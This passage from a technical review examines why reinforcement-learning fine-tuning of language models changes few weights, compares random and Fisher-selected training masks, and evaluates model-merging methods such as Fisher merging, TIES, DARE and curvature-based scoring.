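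### How few weights change

The comparison covered seven algorithms and ten language models. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so it counts as reinforcement learning only in a broad sense.

| Model | Algorithm | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
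| Eurus-2-7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu-3-70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Short training can't fully explain the sparse updates in reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's updates were sparse even after more than 8,000 training steps.

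The changes were spread over nearly all weight matrices, with similar sparsity in each. Only the layer normalization weights stayed nearly the same. The changes to each matrix also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, where rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build a matrix. LoRA, by contrast, forces the rank to be low. Even very sparse changes can have full rank. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes only one changed entry in each row and column, or 0.02% of the entries.

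Mukherjee and colleagues then recorded which weights a full run had changed, returned to the starting model, and repeated the run with the same data and settings, training only those weights. Like lottery-ticket fine-tuning, this method borrows the lottery ticket procedure and requires a full training run first. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 41.9% with DPO, and from 69.8% to 72.2% with PRIME on a mathematics benchmark.

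They also reported that the retrained model was nearly identical to the fully trained one, with 94.0% of weights agreeing to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the retraining froze the weights that the full run had barely moved. If about 80% of the weights were frozen, only 50% to 70% of the others agree. All weights agreed to within 0.0001, but at the learning rate used here, Adam needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far, so many weights may never have moved enough to disagree.

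The set of changed weights is partly repeatable. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59.1% of one run's changed weights and 33.2% of the other's, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance. The starting model therefore influences which weights change, but about 40% of them differ when only the seed changes.

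### What counts as unchanged

These percentages depend on how one measures a change. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose spacing between neighboring numbers grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the spacing is about 0.00012, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With a typical learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that takes Adam at least 60 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which smaller changes can accumulate, but the released model doesn't show them until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

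Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. This misses changes in very small weights, such as one that doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. With a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the unchanged share of Eurus-7B falls from 96.0% to 71.8%, and that of a Mistral model trained with PPO falls from 80.8% to 52.5%. The share for DeepSeek-Math-7B barely changes, from 68.5% to 68.1%. Another Mistral model had only 53.2% of its weights unchanged even at the original tolerance. The other 46.8% changed, which is above the range of 5% to 30%, so that range does not cover every case.

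*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to the weight's size, counting a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.1%. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least about 0.4%, so this is equivalent to checking whether the stored numbers are identical. In the paper's collection of mostly newer models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 19%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but "a small subnetwork" is a poor description when 64% of a model's weights changed.

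### Four explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to near-policy data, meaning answers the model was already likely to give. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Adding an explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the share of unchanged weights only from 68.8% to 69.8%. Some of these comparisons use public models that differ in other ways, but the source of the data clearly matters more than whether the algorithm counts as reinforcement learning.

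Zhu and colleagues propose that the pretrained model's geometry determines where the changes go. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's answer probabilities only slightly. If $d$ is the step, $F$ the Fisher matrix and $K$ the allowed change in those probabilities, then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d \le K, \qquad \|d\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the step can go. This limits the size of the step but doesn't determine its location. Zhu and colleagues argue that such small steps favor directions of low curvature. As a stand-in for high curvature, they used the weights that LIFT trains, which are the largest after low-rank simplification. Reinforcement learning changed these "principal" weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

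An experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base tested whether geometry causes this pattern by rotating the weights in two layers without changing the model's function. In the rotated layers, the weights that changed during training overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. This shows that the location of the changes depends on the pretrained weights, but not that curvature is the cause. Rotation also changes the size of each weight, and small weights cross the bfloat16 threshold more easily, so the precision explanation predicts the same result.

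Limited precision accounts for much of the visible sparsity. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and others in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. Many weights that appear unchanged therefore received updates too small to show at lower precision. But precision alone cannot explain the sparsity, because supervised fine-tuning in the same format changes nearly every weight.

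The optimizer also affects how sparse the updates are. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so two weights whose gradients differ by a factor of 1,000 can still move by similar amounts. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would move one 1,000 times as far as the other. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with four optimizers, including AdamW, a common version of Adam, and RMSProp, which rescales gradients like Adam but lacks momentum (an average over recent gradients).

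| Optimizer | Rescales gradients | Weights unchanged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 91.30% | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | Yes | 86.47% | 71.1% |
| SGD | No | 99.99% | 70.0% |
| SGD with momentum | No | 99.99% | 67.3% |

SGD matched AdamW while changing hundreds of times fewer weights, counting only changes of at least 0.00001. This is good evidence that AdamW changes many weights that don't need to change. It doesn't prove that one could freeze the other 99.99% of weights, because many smaller changes can add up.

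The explanations are compatible. Near-policy data can keep gradients small, the pretrained weights influence where changes become visible, the optimizer determines how far a small gradient moves a weight, and rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes. None of them shows that the model could have learned the task only by changing those weights.

### Random masks in supervised fine-tuning

Comparing a chosen mask with a random mask of the same size tests whether the choice of weights matters. Random masks were usually a weak baseline in supervised fine-tuning until Xu and Zhang (2024) tuned the learning rate for them in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*. They trained OPT language models on 1,000 examples from each of 11 language tasks, updating only randomly selected weights in two kinds of attention matrix. The table shows average scores.

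| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Sparse masks needed much higher learning rates, probably because each trainable weight had to move further. If every weight has the same effect on the output per unit of movement and only 1% of the weights can move, each must move 100 times as far to produce the same total change. On one sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the best learning rate followed this rule exactly, rising from $10^{-6}$ for full training to $10^{-4}$ for 1% of the weights, $10^{-3}$ for 0.1% and $10^{-2}$ for 0.01%. Other tasks followed it more loosely.

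Such learning rates would normally make training diverge. Xu and Zhang found that freezing most weights leaves a flatter loss landscape, and they proved a version of this for linear regression with many more weights than examples. In that setting, freezing weights multiplies the curvatures by roughly the fraction of weights still being trained. Gradient descent is stable when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so training 1% of the weights allows a learning rate about 100 times as high. Low learning rates failed because training was too slow, and accuracy kept improving when Xu and Zhang trained for longer.

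Random masks did less well relative to full training when there was more data. On a reading task with 27,300 training examples, OPT-1.3B scored 81.2% with full training, 80.1% with training limited to a random 0.1% of the weights, and 74.5% with 0.01%. With only 1,000 examples, the 0.01% mask did slightly better than full training. Randomness itself seems to help, since choosing whole columns of a matrix gave worse results than choosing the same number of scattered weights.

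### The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran the same test in reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems or on sorting names alphabetically. In each run, they chose 1% of the entries in every weight matrix at random and froze the rest.

Nearly all of the 20 random masks tested matched or beat full training. Any two masks had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005, meaning that the weights they shared made up about 0.5% of the weights in at least one of them. Chance predicts the same value, because two random 1% masks share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%. The success of such different masks is good evidence that these models have no single privileged subnetwork for these tasks.

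With five masks at each density, training as few as 0.05% of the weights performed close to full training. Performance dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Training only the first or last layer did worse than training a random 1% of the whole model. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that pretrained models contain many subnetworks that can learn the task, and that a large enough random selection of weights will be one of them.

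The result is consistent with Frankle and Carbin's finding that random masks make poor lottery tickets, because the frozen weights here are pretrained and stay in the network.

Adewuyi and colleagues start their explanation from the same limit on $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top F d$ that Zhu and colleagues use. Suppose that only $r$ directions in the space of weights noticeably affect the model's answers, and that each is spread over many weights. Changing a random set of somewhat more than $r$ weights can then probably move the model in any of those directions. They estimated $r$ at about 44 for the smaller model on the sorting task.

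This estimate only weakly supports the theory, because it comes from the 150 gradients of one training run, which cannot span more than 150 directions whatever the model. The theory also suggests that a few hundred weights should be enough, but performance was already dropping sharply at 49,000. The idea that a few directions matter may still be right, but it doesn't predict where random masks stop working.

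### Why a low Fisher value limits the gradient

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, argue that the choice of weights does matter and that the Fisher diagonal can guide it. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let

$$h_i = \frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$$

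where the average is over questions and over answers sampled from the model. This is the true Fisher diagonal, with answers in place of labels, so computing it requires no rewards.

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward $r$, and the slope of that average for weight $i$ is $g_i = \mathbb{E}[r\,h_i]$. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, $h_i$ averages zero for every question. Subtracting the question's average reward $\bar r$ therefore changes nothing:

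$$g_i = \mathbb{E}[(r - \bar r)\,h_i]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

The first factor is the spread of the rewards. If an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, the spread is at most 0.5. A weight with a Fisher value of 0.0004, whose square root is 0.02, then has a slope of at most $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$. If the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, the spread is zero and that question contributes nothing to the slope.

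The same bound holds for supervised fine-tuning, but the first factor measures how far the training answers are from the model's own. If the only training answer to a question has a probability of 1% under the model, the factor is $\sqrt{1/0.01 - 1} \approx 10$, or 20 times the maximum for right-or-wrong rewards. This fits the finding that near-policy data produce sparser changes, although a higher bound doesn't guarantee larger gradients.

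As with FISH Mask, a weight with a high Fisher value doesn't necessarily have a steep slope. Adam also rescales the gradients, so a weight with a small slope can still move a lot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they bound the gradient at one moment, not the total change over training.

They also asked why Fisher values are low. A weight affects the model's choice of the next token only if it changes the scores of some likely tokens more than others. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally hardly changes the choice between them. In their tests, the average Fisher value per token was 16% of what it would be if all tokens were equally likely, and it fell to 4% during training. But Fisher values are also low when the model is nearly certain of one token, however the scores of the other tokens respond. The comparison does not separate this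 effect from that of weights changing the scores of likely tokens by similar amounts.

### Fisher masks against random masks

Zhang and colleagues measured the Fisher diagonal of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 800 of its own answers before training. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the steepest slopes, compared with 1% expected by chance. They then trained only the highest-scoring weights, using a fixed mask, and compared the results with two random masks of the same size. The model answered 22.65% of MATH-500 benchmark questions correctly before training and 56.41% after full training. The scores below are averages over four training seeds, with the share of the full gain in brackets.

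| Weights trained | Fisher mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65% (80%) | 23.21% (2%) |
| 0.1% | 51.41% (85%) | 23.90% (4%) |
| 0.5% | 54.00% (93%) | 26.42% (11%) |
| 1% | 55.03% (96%) | 31.07% (25%) |
| 5% | 56.01% (99%) | 47.59% (74%) |

Training a random 1% of the weights recovered only a quarter of the gain here, but it matched full training in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments. The Fisher mask worked well, and 71% to 78% of the weights it selected still ranked among the highest later in full training.

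A second test used on-policy distillation, in which a larger model scores each token that the smaller one writes. On 30 competition problems, training a random 0.5% of the weights lowered the smaller model's score slightly, from 16.25% before training to 15.05%, while training the 0.5% selected by Fisher masks recovered 89% of the gain from training all the weights. When 5% of the weights were trained, the two kinds of mask differed by only 2.45 percentage points.

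Zhu and colleagues earlier compared masks that trained at least half the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. Their scores for choosing which weights to train require only the pretrained weights. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after 320 training steps.

| Weights trained | Density | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44% |
| Small | 59% | 56.69% |
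| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.24% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.40% |
| Random | 74% | 55.34% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.82% |

Avoiding the principal weights seems to help, but the differences are small, and two of the benchmarks are sets of competition problems with noisy scores. The choice of mask appears to have mattered far less at these densities than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

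### What could reconcile the results

The experiments on Fisher masks and multiple tickets used very different learning rates.

| | Multiple Ticket experiments | Fisher experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Tasks | Mathematics, sorting names | Mathematics |
| Random masks | Same density in every matrix | Drawn from the whole model |
| Updates | 100 or 150 | 1,000 |
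| Learning rate, all weights | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Learning rate, 1% of weights | $10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Learning rate, 0.1% of weights | $10^{-3}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate 100-fold when training 1% of the weights and 1,000-fold when training 0.1%, in line with the arithmetic for sparse masks. Zhang and colleagues used the same low rate for every mask. Adam moves a weight by roughly one learning rate per step at most, so the weights in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could move by about 0.0005 over 1,000 updates. In the Multiple Ticket experiments, weights in a 1% mask could move by about 0.01 in 100 updates, which is 20 times as far, and weights in a 0.1% mask could move 200 times as far.

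A low learning rate would hurt random masks much more than Fisher masks. Moving a weight by a small amount $\delta$ typically changes the logarithm of an answer's probability by about $\delta\sqrt{F_i}$, where $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher value. A weight with 100 times the Fisher value therefore has ten times the effect for the same movement. Zhang and colleagues' sparsest random masks left the model almost exactly where it started, which looks more like training that barely changed the model than training that went wrong. The steady improvement with density also fits this explanation, because more weights can produce a larger total change at the same learning rate.

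The most likely explanation is that Fisher values identify weights that learn well at an ordinary learning rate, while many other sets of weights can learn the same tasks at a higher one. If so, the choice of weights mainly affects how far and how fast they have to move. Nobody has shown this directly, and the tasks and models also differ. Xu and Zhang's results with larger datasets suggest that random masks could fall behind when there is more to learn. The Multiple Ticket runs were also short and used small models.

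The direct test would be to train the same model on the same task with each kind of mask, using the best learning rate for each. It would also help to shuffle the Fisher mask within each layer, as Frankle and colleagues did for pruning before training. Zhang and colleagues compared the Fisher mask only with masks drawn uniformly from the whole model, so part of its advantage could come from how many weights it selects in each layer rather than which ones.

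Even if tuning closes the gap in accuracy, a Fisher mask could be the safer choice. Adewuyi and colleagues saw training collapse more often with random masks than with full training. They suspect, but did not test, that random masks also cause more forgetting. A Fisher mask needs only 800 sampled answers and their gradients, a small addition to a run of 1,000 updates with 32 answers each. As with other scattered masks, neither kind reduced the computation for training.

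## Choosing which weights to keep when merging models

The simplest ways to merge fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are to average their weights or to add up their task vectors, the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy's weights. Both lose accuracy because changes learned for one task interfere with the other tasks. Two possible remedies use estimates of curvature. One gives each model more influence over the weights to which its task is most sensitive, and the other undoes the changes its task doesn't need.

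### Why averaging works at all

Averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually produces a network that performs badly, because the same feature may be represented by different neurons in each. Fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights, so their neurons still correspond. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) note in *TIES-Merging* that these copies share part of their training. Networks with a shared start often have linear mode connectivity, which means they can be averaged without necessarily raising the error.

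Frankle and colleagues tested this property with copies trained on the same task. Merging requires more, because the merged weights must have a low loss on every task. In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) assume that all the fine-tuned copies lie in the same basin of each task's loss.

Even then, the changes can interfere. If fine-tuning raises a weight by 0.6 in one model and leaves it unchanged in another that hardly uses it, the average change is 0.3, half of what the first task needs. If fine-tuning instead lowers the weight by 0.6 in the second model, the average change is zero and performance suffers on both tasks. Yadav and colleagues found such sign conflicts even between two models, and the conflicts became more common as the number of models rose to 11.

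### Weighting each model by its curvature

Suppose that fine-tuning on task $t$ ended at a minimum, $\theta_t$, and that the loss near it is a parabola with Hessian $H_t$. Leaving out a constant, the combined loss of a merged model $\theta$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \lambda_t\, (\theta - \theta_t)^\top H_t\, (\theta - \theta_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the importance of the task. At the lowest point the derivative $\sum_t \lambda_t H_t(\theta - \theta_t)$ is zero, so

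$$\theta^* = \Big(\sum_t \lambda_t H_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \lambda_t H_t\, \theta_t$$

If every task has the same Hessian, it cancels and leaves an ordinary weighted average. If the Hessians are diagonal, each weight $i$ has its own average, in which the models count in proportion to their curvature. With the Fisher diagonal $F_t$ as the estimate of curvature, this becomes

$$\theta^*_i = \frac{\sum_t \lambda_t F_{t,i}\, \theta_{t,i}}{\sum_t \lambda_t F_{t,i}}$$

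This is Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel (2021) derived differently in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. Like Kirkpatrick and colleagues in elastic weight consolidation, they treated each trained model as the center of a normal distribution. They then looked for the weights that are most probable under all the distributions together.

For example, one weight might be 1 in the first model, with curvature 9, and 0 in the second, with curvature 1. The formula gives $(9 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/10 = 0.9$, and the total loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.81 = 0.45$. The plain mean, 0.5, gives a higher total loss of 1.25, but a lower loss on the second task, 0.125 instead of 0.405.

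Fisher merging makes the same three approximations as Optimal Brain Damage, but it uses them to balance models and does not select any weights.

### How well Fisher merging works

For each of three text-classification datasets, Matena and Raffel first merged five BERT-Base models that other people had fine-tuned on that dataset. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three and did about as well as running all five models and averaging their predictions, which takes five times the computation. On three scientific-text tasks, they merged a fine-tuned model with one trained further on text from the same field. Fisher merging scored 83.1, 73.2 and 81.3, compared with 82.8, 72.5 and 81.7 for plain averaging. Those differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

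Most of the computation goes into estimating the Fisher diagonal. For a BERT-Base model and a small dataset, this took about $9.1 \times 10^{13}$ operations, while the averaging took $4 \times 10^8$ and one test of the merged model took $2 \times 10^{12}$. Matena and Raffel put the total at about a sixth of the computation for fine-tuning. That appears to count a single test, but they searched over 50 values of $\lambda_t$. With 50 tests, the total rises to about a third. Estimating the Fisher diagonal from fewer examples reduces the computation. With 256 examples instead of the full training set, accuracy in one merge fell only from 73.4% to 72.7%. The Fisher values can also be reused in later merges.

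Other groups' results conflict on how well Fisher weights work for merging models trained on different tasks. When Yadav and colleagues merged eight single-task versions of ViT-B/32, an image model, Fisher weights gave 68.3% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging. Lu and colleagues got 53.9% with Fisher weights and 65.3% with plain averaging on the same eight tasks. They attribute the low Fisher result to the diagonal approximation being too coarse, but Yadav and colleagues used a diagonal approximation too.

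A likelier cause is the choice of labels. Yadav and colleagues define the Fisher diagonal with labels drawn from the model's predictions, while Lu and colleagues used the true labels. With true labels, a model that fits its training data almost perfectly can have Fisher values close to zero, so it loses its influence over every weight in the merge. If the curvature of 9 in the example were estimated as 0.09, the merged value would be about 0.08 and the total loss 3.79, three times that of the plain mean. This explanation is not certain, because Li and colleagues also computed Fisher values with true labels when merging T5 language models, and they did beat plain averaging.

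### Curvature along shared directions

The formula with full Hessians is out of reach for a whole model. Lu and colleagues' method, EpiMer, solves it for a limited set of directions in each layer:

1. Split each task's change to the layer into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition, and keep the strongest 32.
2. Pool the patterns from all eight tasks and adjust them to be at right angles to one another, which gives 256 directions.
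3. Express each task's change and its Fisher diagonal in terms of these directions.
4. Solve the formula exactly with the resulting 256 by 256 matrices, multiply the solution by a scaling factor and convert it back into weights.

A diagonal matrix usually gains off-diagonal entries in step 3. Take two weights with curvatures 9 and 1, and describe their movement by two new directions, one in which both rise together and one in which the first rises as the second falls. The curvature matrix becomes

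$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Lu and colleagues are only partly right to say that this captures curvature between weights that the diagonal misses. The new entries describe interactions between directions, but they follow entirely from the two original curvatures. If the two weights could compensate for each other, that information is missing from the Fisher diagonal, and a change of coordinates cannot restore it.

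TSV-M, an earlier method, uses the same directions as EpiMer but doesn't account for curvature, so comparing the two isolates the effect of curvature. The table shows average accuracy on the eight image tasks.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.3% | 71.0% | 79.1% |
| Fisher merging | 53.9% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| TSV-M | 82.2% | 86.5% | 90.59% |
| EpiMer | 83.3% | 87.0% | 90.65% |
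| Separate specialists | 90.9% | 92.9% | 94.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement over plain averaging comes from the directions and the scaling. Curvature adds 0.06 to 1.1 points, and only with the right scaling factor. TSV-M outperformed EpiMer at every scaling factor tested except 1, the largest, where EpiMer did better.

Lu and colleagues also worked out when curvature should help. Let $\tau_t$ be the task vectors, let the $\lambda_t$ add up to 1, and let $\bar H$ and $\bar\tau$ be the averages over tasks. The gain over plain averaging is then

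$$\eta = c^\top \bar H^{-1} c, \qquad c = \sum_t \lambda_t\, (H_t - \bar H)(\tau_t - \bar\tau)$$

In the one-weight example, with 0 as the pretrained value, $\bar H$ is 5 and $c$ is 2, so $\eta$ is $4/5 = 0.8$. This equals the difference between 1.25 and 0.45. If all tasks have the same curvature, $\eta$ is zero and plain averaging is the best choice.

Real models may be close to that case. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different skills and found very similar curvature in all of them, which they give as the reason plain averaging is so hard to beat. However, when Lu and colleagues compared networks, their $\eta$ was a poor guide to how much each gained from using curvature. It was largest for ViT-L/14, which gained least. They suggest that this network had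 little room left to improve.

### From weights to changes

Weighted averaging keeps part of every change, while selection keeps some changes whole and resets the other weights to their pretrained values. In the example, where only the first model changed the weight, keeping the change gives a total loss of 0.5, undoing it gives 4.5, and the best weighted average gives 0.45. Good selection can therefore be nearly as effective as weighted averaging.

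Optimal Brain Damage's saliency adapts easily to this choice. Undoing a change $d_i$ moves the weight back by $d_i$ instead of all the way to zero, so the change replaces the weight in the formula:

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{ii}\, d_i^2$$

A change of 0.1 at a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a change of 0.5 at a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.125. Ranking by saliency would therefore keep the first change, while ranking by size would keep the second.

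This saliency estimates how much undoing a change would raise the loss on the model's own task, but keeping the change can also raise the loss on the other task. In the example, undoing the change raises the first task's loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 1$, and keeping it raises the second task's loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 1$. The right choice depends on which task has the higher curvature, so keeping a change with a high saliency can still hurt the other task more than it helps its own. The scoring methods below don't compare curvature across tasks.

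### Keeping the largest changes

TIES, the method that Yadav and colleagues introduced, selects changes by size and sign:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes, typically 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that have this sign, and ignore the others and the zeros.

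Suppose four models change a weight by 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.01. Step 1 removes the 0.01, step 2 chooses the positive sign because 0.6 + 0.4 is more than 0.3, and step 3 averages 0.6 and 0.4 to get a change of 0.5. A plain average of all four changes would give 0.18.

The first step applies magnitude pruning to the changes. Across eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of changes in a single model gave about the same performance as keeping them all. The table shows average scores for merged T5 language models and image models, with settings tuned on validation data for every merging method except plain averaging.

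| Method | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| Adding task vectors | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

TIES did best among the merging methods, although it doesn't use curvature. It closed about a third to three fifths of the gap between plain averaging and the specialist models. Its performance depended on tuning. With fixed settings, it scored 69.7 on T5-Base, compared with 73.2 for adding the task vectors.

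### Dropping changes at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly chooses which fine-tuning changes to keep instead of scoring them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete each change with probability $p$ and multiply the remaining ones by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size, so every layer's output stays the same on average.

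The random choice adds noise around that average, but wide layers smooth it out. If fine-tuning changes an output by a sum of $n$ equal contributions, the noise is a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}$$

of the total. For 4,096 inputs, that is about 5% when $p$ is 0.9 and 16% when $p$ is 0.99. Real contributions differ in size and partly cancel, which makes the relative noise larger. Still, the formula fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. A model with 70 billion weights lost little when they deleted 99% of its changes.

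DARE works because fine-tuning on example answers makes only small changes, usually moving a weight by less than 0.002. When Yu and colleagues deleted just 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, instead of the changes, performance collapsed. Rescaling was also essential, since deleting 30% or 40% of the changes without it noticeably hurt the models.

They then merged three 13-billion-weight models, one specialized in following instructions, one in mathematics and one in programming. The merged models often beat the specialized ones, by as much as 19.57% on MBPP, a programming test. That figure is little evidence of how well DARE works, because the programming model was weak. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Iterative Merging*, tested the same models and found that the programming model scored 27.2% on MBPP, lower than the instruction-following model's 31.4%.

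Comparing DARE with TIES is more informative. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, who tested Llama-2 and Qwen2; Park, Lee and Sohn (2026), who tested RoBERTa in *Saliency-Aware Model Merging*; and Mahdavinia and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1. In the first four rows, DARE also uses TIES's vote on signs.

| Merged models | Simple merging | Largest changes (TIES) | Random changes (DARE) |
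|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama-2-13B specialists | 41.07 | 43.21 | 42.83 |
| Qwen2-7B and three later checkpoints | 72.17 | 72.12 | 73.01 |
| Eight RoBERTa-Base specialists | 67.8 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Eight RoBERTa-Large specialists | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| Five Llama 3.1 8B specialists | 55.1 | 56.5 | 41.7 |

Random selection was slightly better than selection by size in three of the five tests and slightly worse in one, so size is a weak guide to which changes a merged model needs. *CABS* (2025) gives two reasons why keeping the largest changes often does worse than keeping random ones. Different models tend to make their largest changes to the same weights, so the selected changes overlap more often than random ones do. Two random selections that each keep 10% of the changes have only 1% of all weights in common. The largest changes also cluster in certain parts of the network.

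In the last test, DARE did far worse than plain averaging, and Mahdavinia and colleagues conclude that random deletion is harmful. It is unclear why DARE did so badly. Yu and colleagues report that it fails after long further pretraining, when weights have changed by about 0.03. But DARE worked well on the Qwen2 checkpoints, which had been further pretrained on a dataset of more than 200 billion tokens. So the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation, and the drop rate may matter as much.

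Researchers also disagree about why DARE works when it does. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random deletion is sufficient but not necessary. To first order, the loss depends on each change multiplied by its gradient. If an edit is random with respect to these products, its effects on the loss tend to cancel, even if it treats positive and negative changes differently.

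### Scoring changes by curvature

Wang and colleagues' method, Optimal Brain Iterative Merging, uses the saliency $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{ii}d_i^2$ with the layer-wise Hessian, $2XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs. The score for a change to the weight on input $q$ is then

$$s_q = d_q^2\, \|X_{q,:}\|^2$$

which is the square of Wanda's score with the change in place of the weight. It takes only forward passes through the model, on about 100 examples. The method derives directly from Optimal Brain Damage. It does not use Optimal Brain Surgeon's interactions or its compensating update.

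The method also assigns each weight to at most one model, so it doesn't need to average changes from different models. In each layer, the first model gets the weights where its changes have the highest saliency, the next model gets its highest-saliency weights from those that remain, and so on. The order rotates from layer to layer because later models miss out on some of their best weights. When the mathematics model was always last, it averaged 31.89% on two mathematics tests, compared with 40.93% when it was always first.

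On the three Llama-2-13B specialist models, the method averaged 45.23 over six tests, while the best of six other merging methods averaged 43.37. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of each of the two ideas by switching it on and off.

| Changes selected by | Average where signs agree | One model per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 43.21 | 44.77 |
| Saliency | 44.32 | 45.23 |

Selecting weights by saliency instead of size added 1.11 points with averaging and 0.46 without it. Giving each weight to one model added more in both cases. The 0.46-point gain came from one programming test, HumanEval, where the score rose from 21.95% to 25.61%, or six more correct answers out of 164. On the other five tests together, selection by size scored slightly higher.

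The choice of examples also made little difference. Scoring the mathematics model's changes on programming examples instead of mathematics examples lowered its average from 40.37% to 39.66%. The ranking therefore seems to depend mostly on which inputs are large in general, rather than on what is needed for mathematics.

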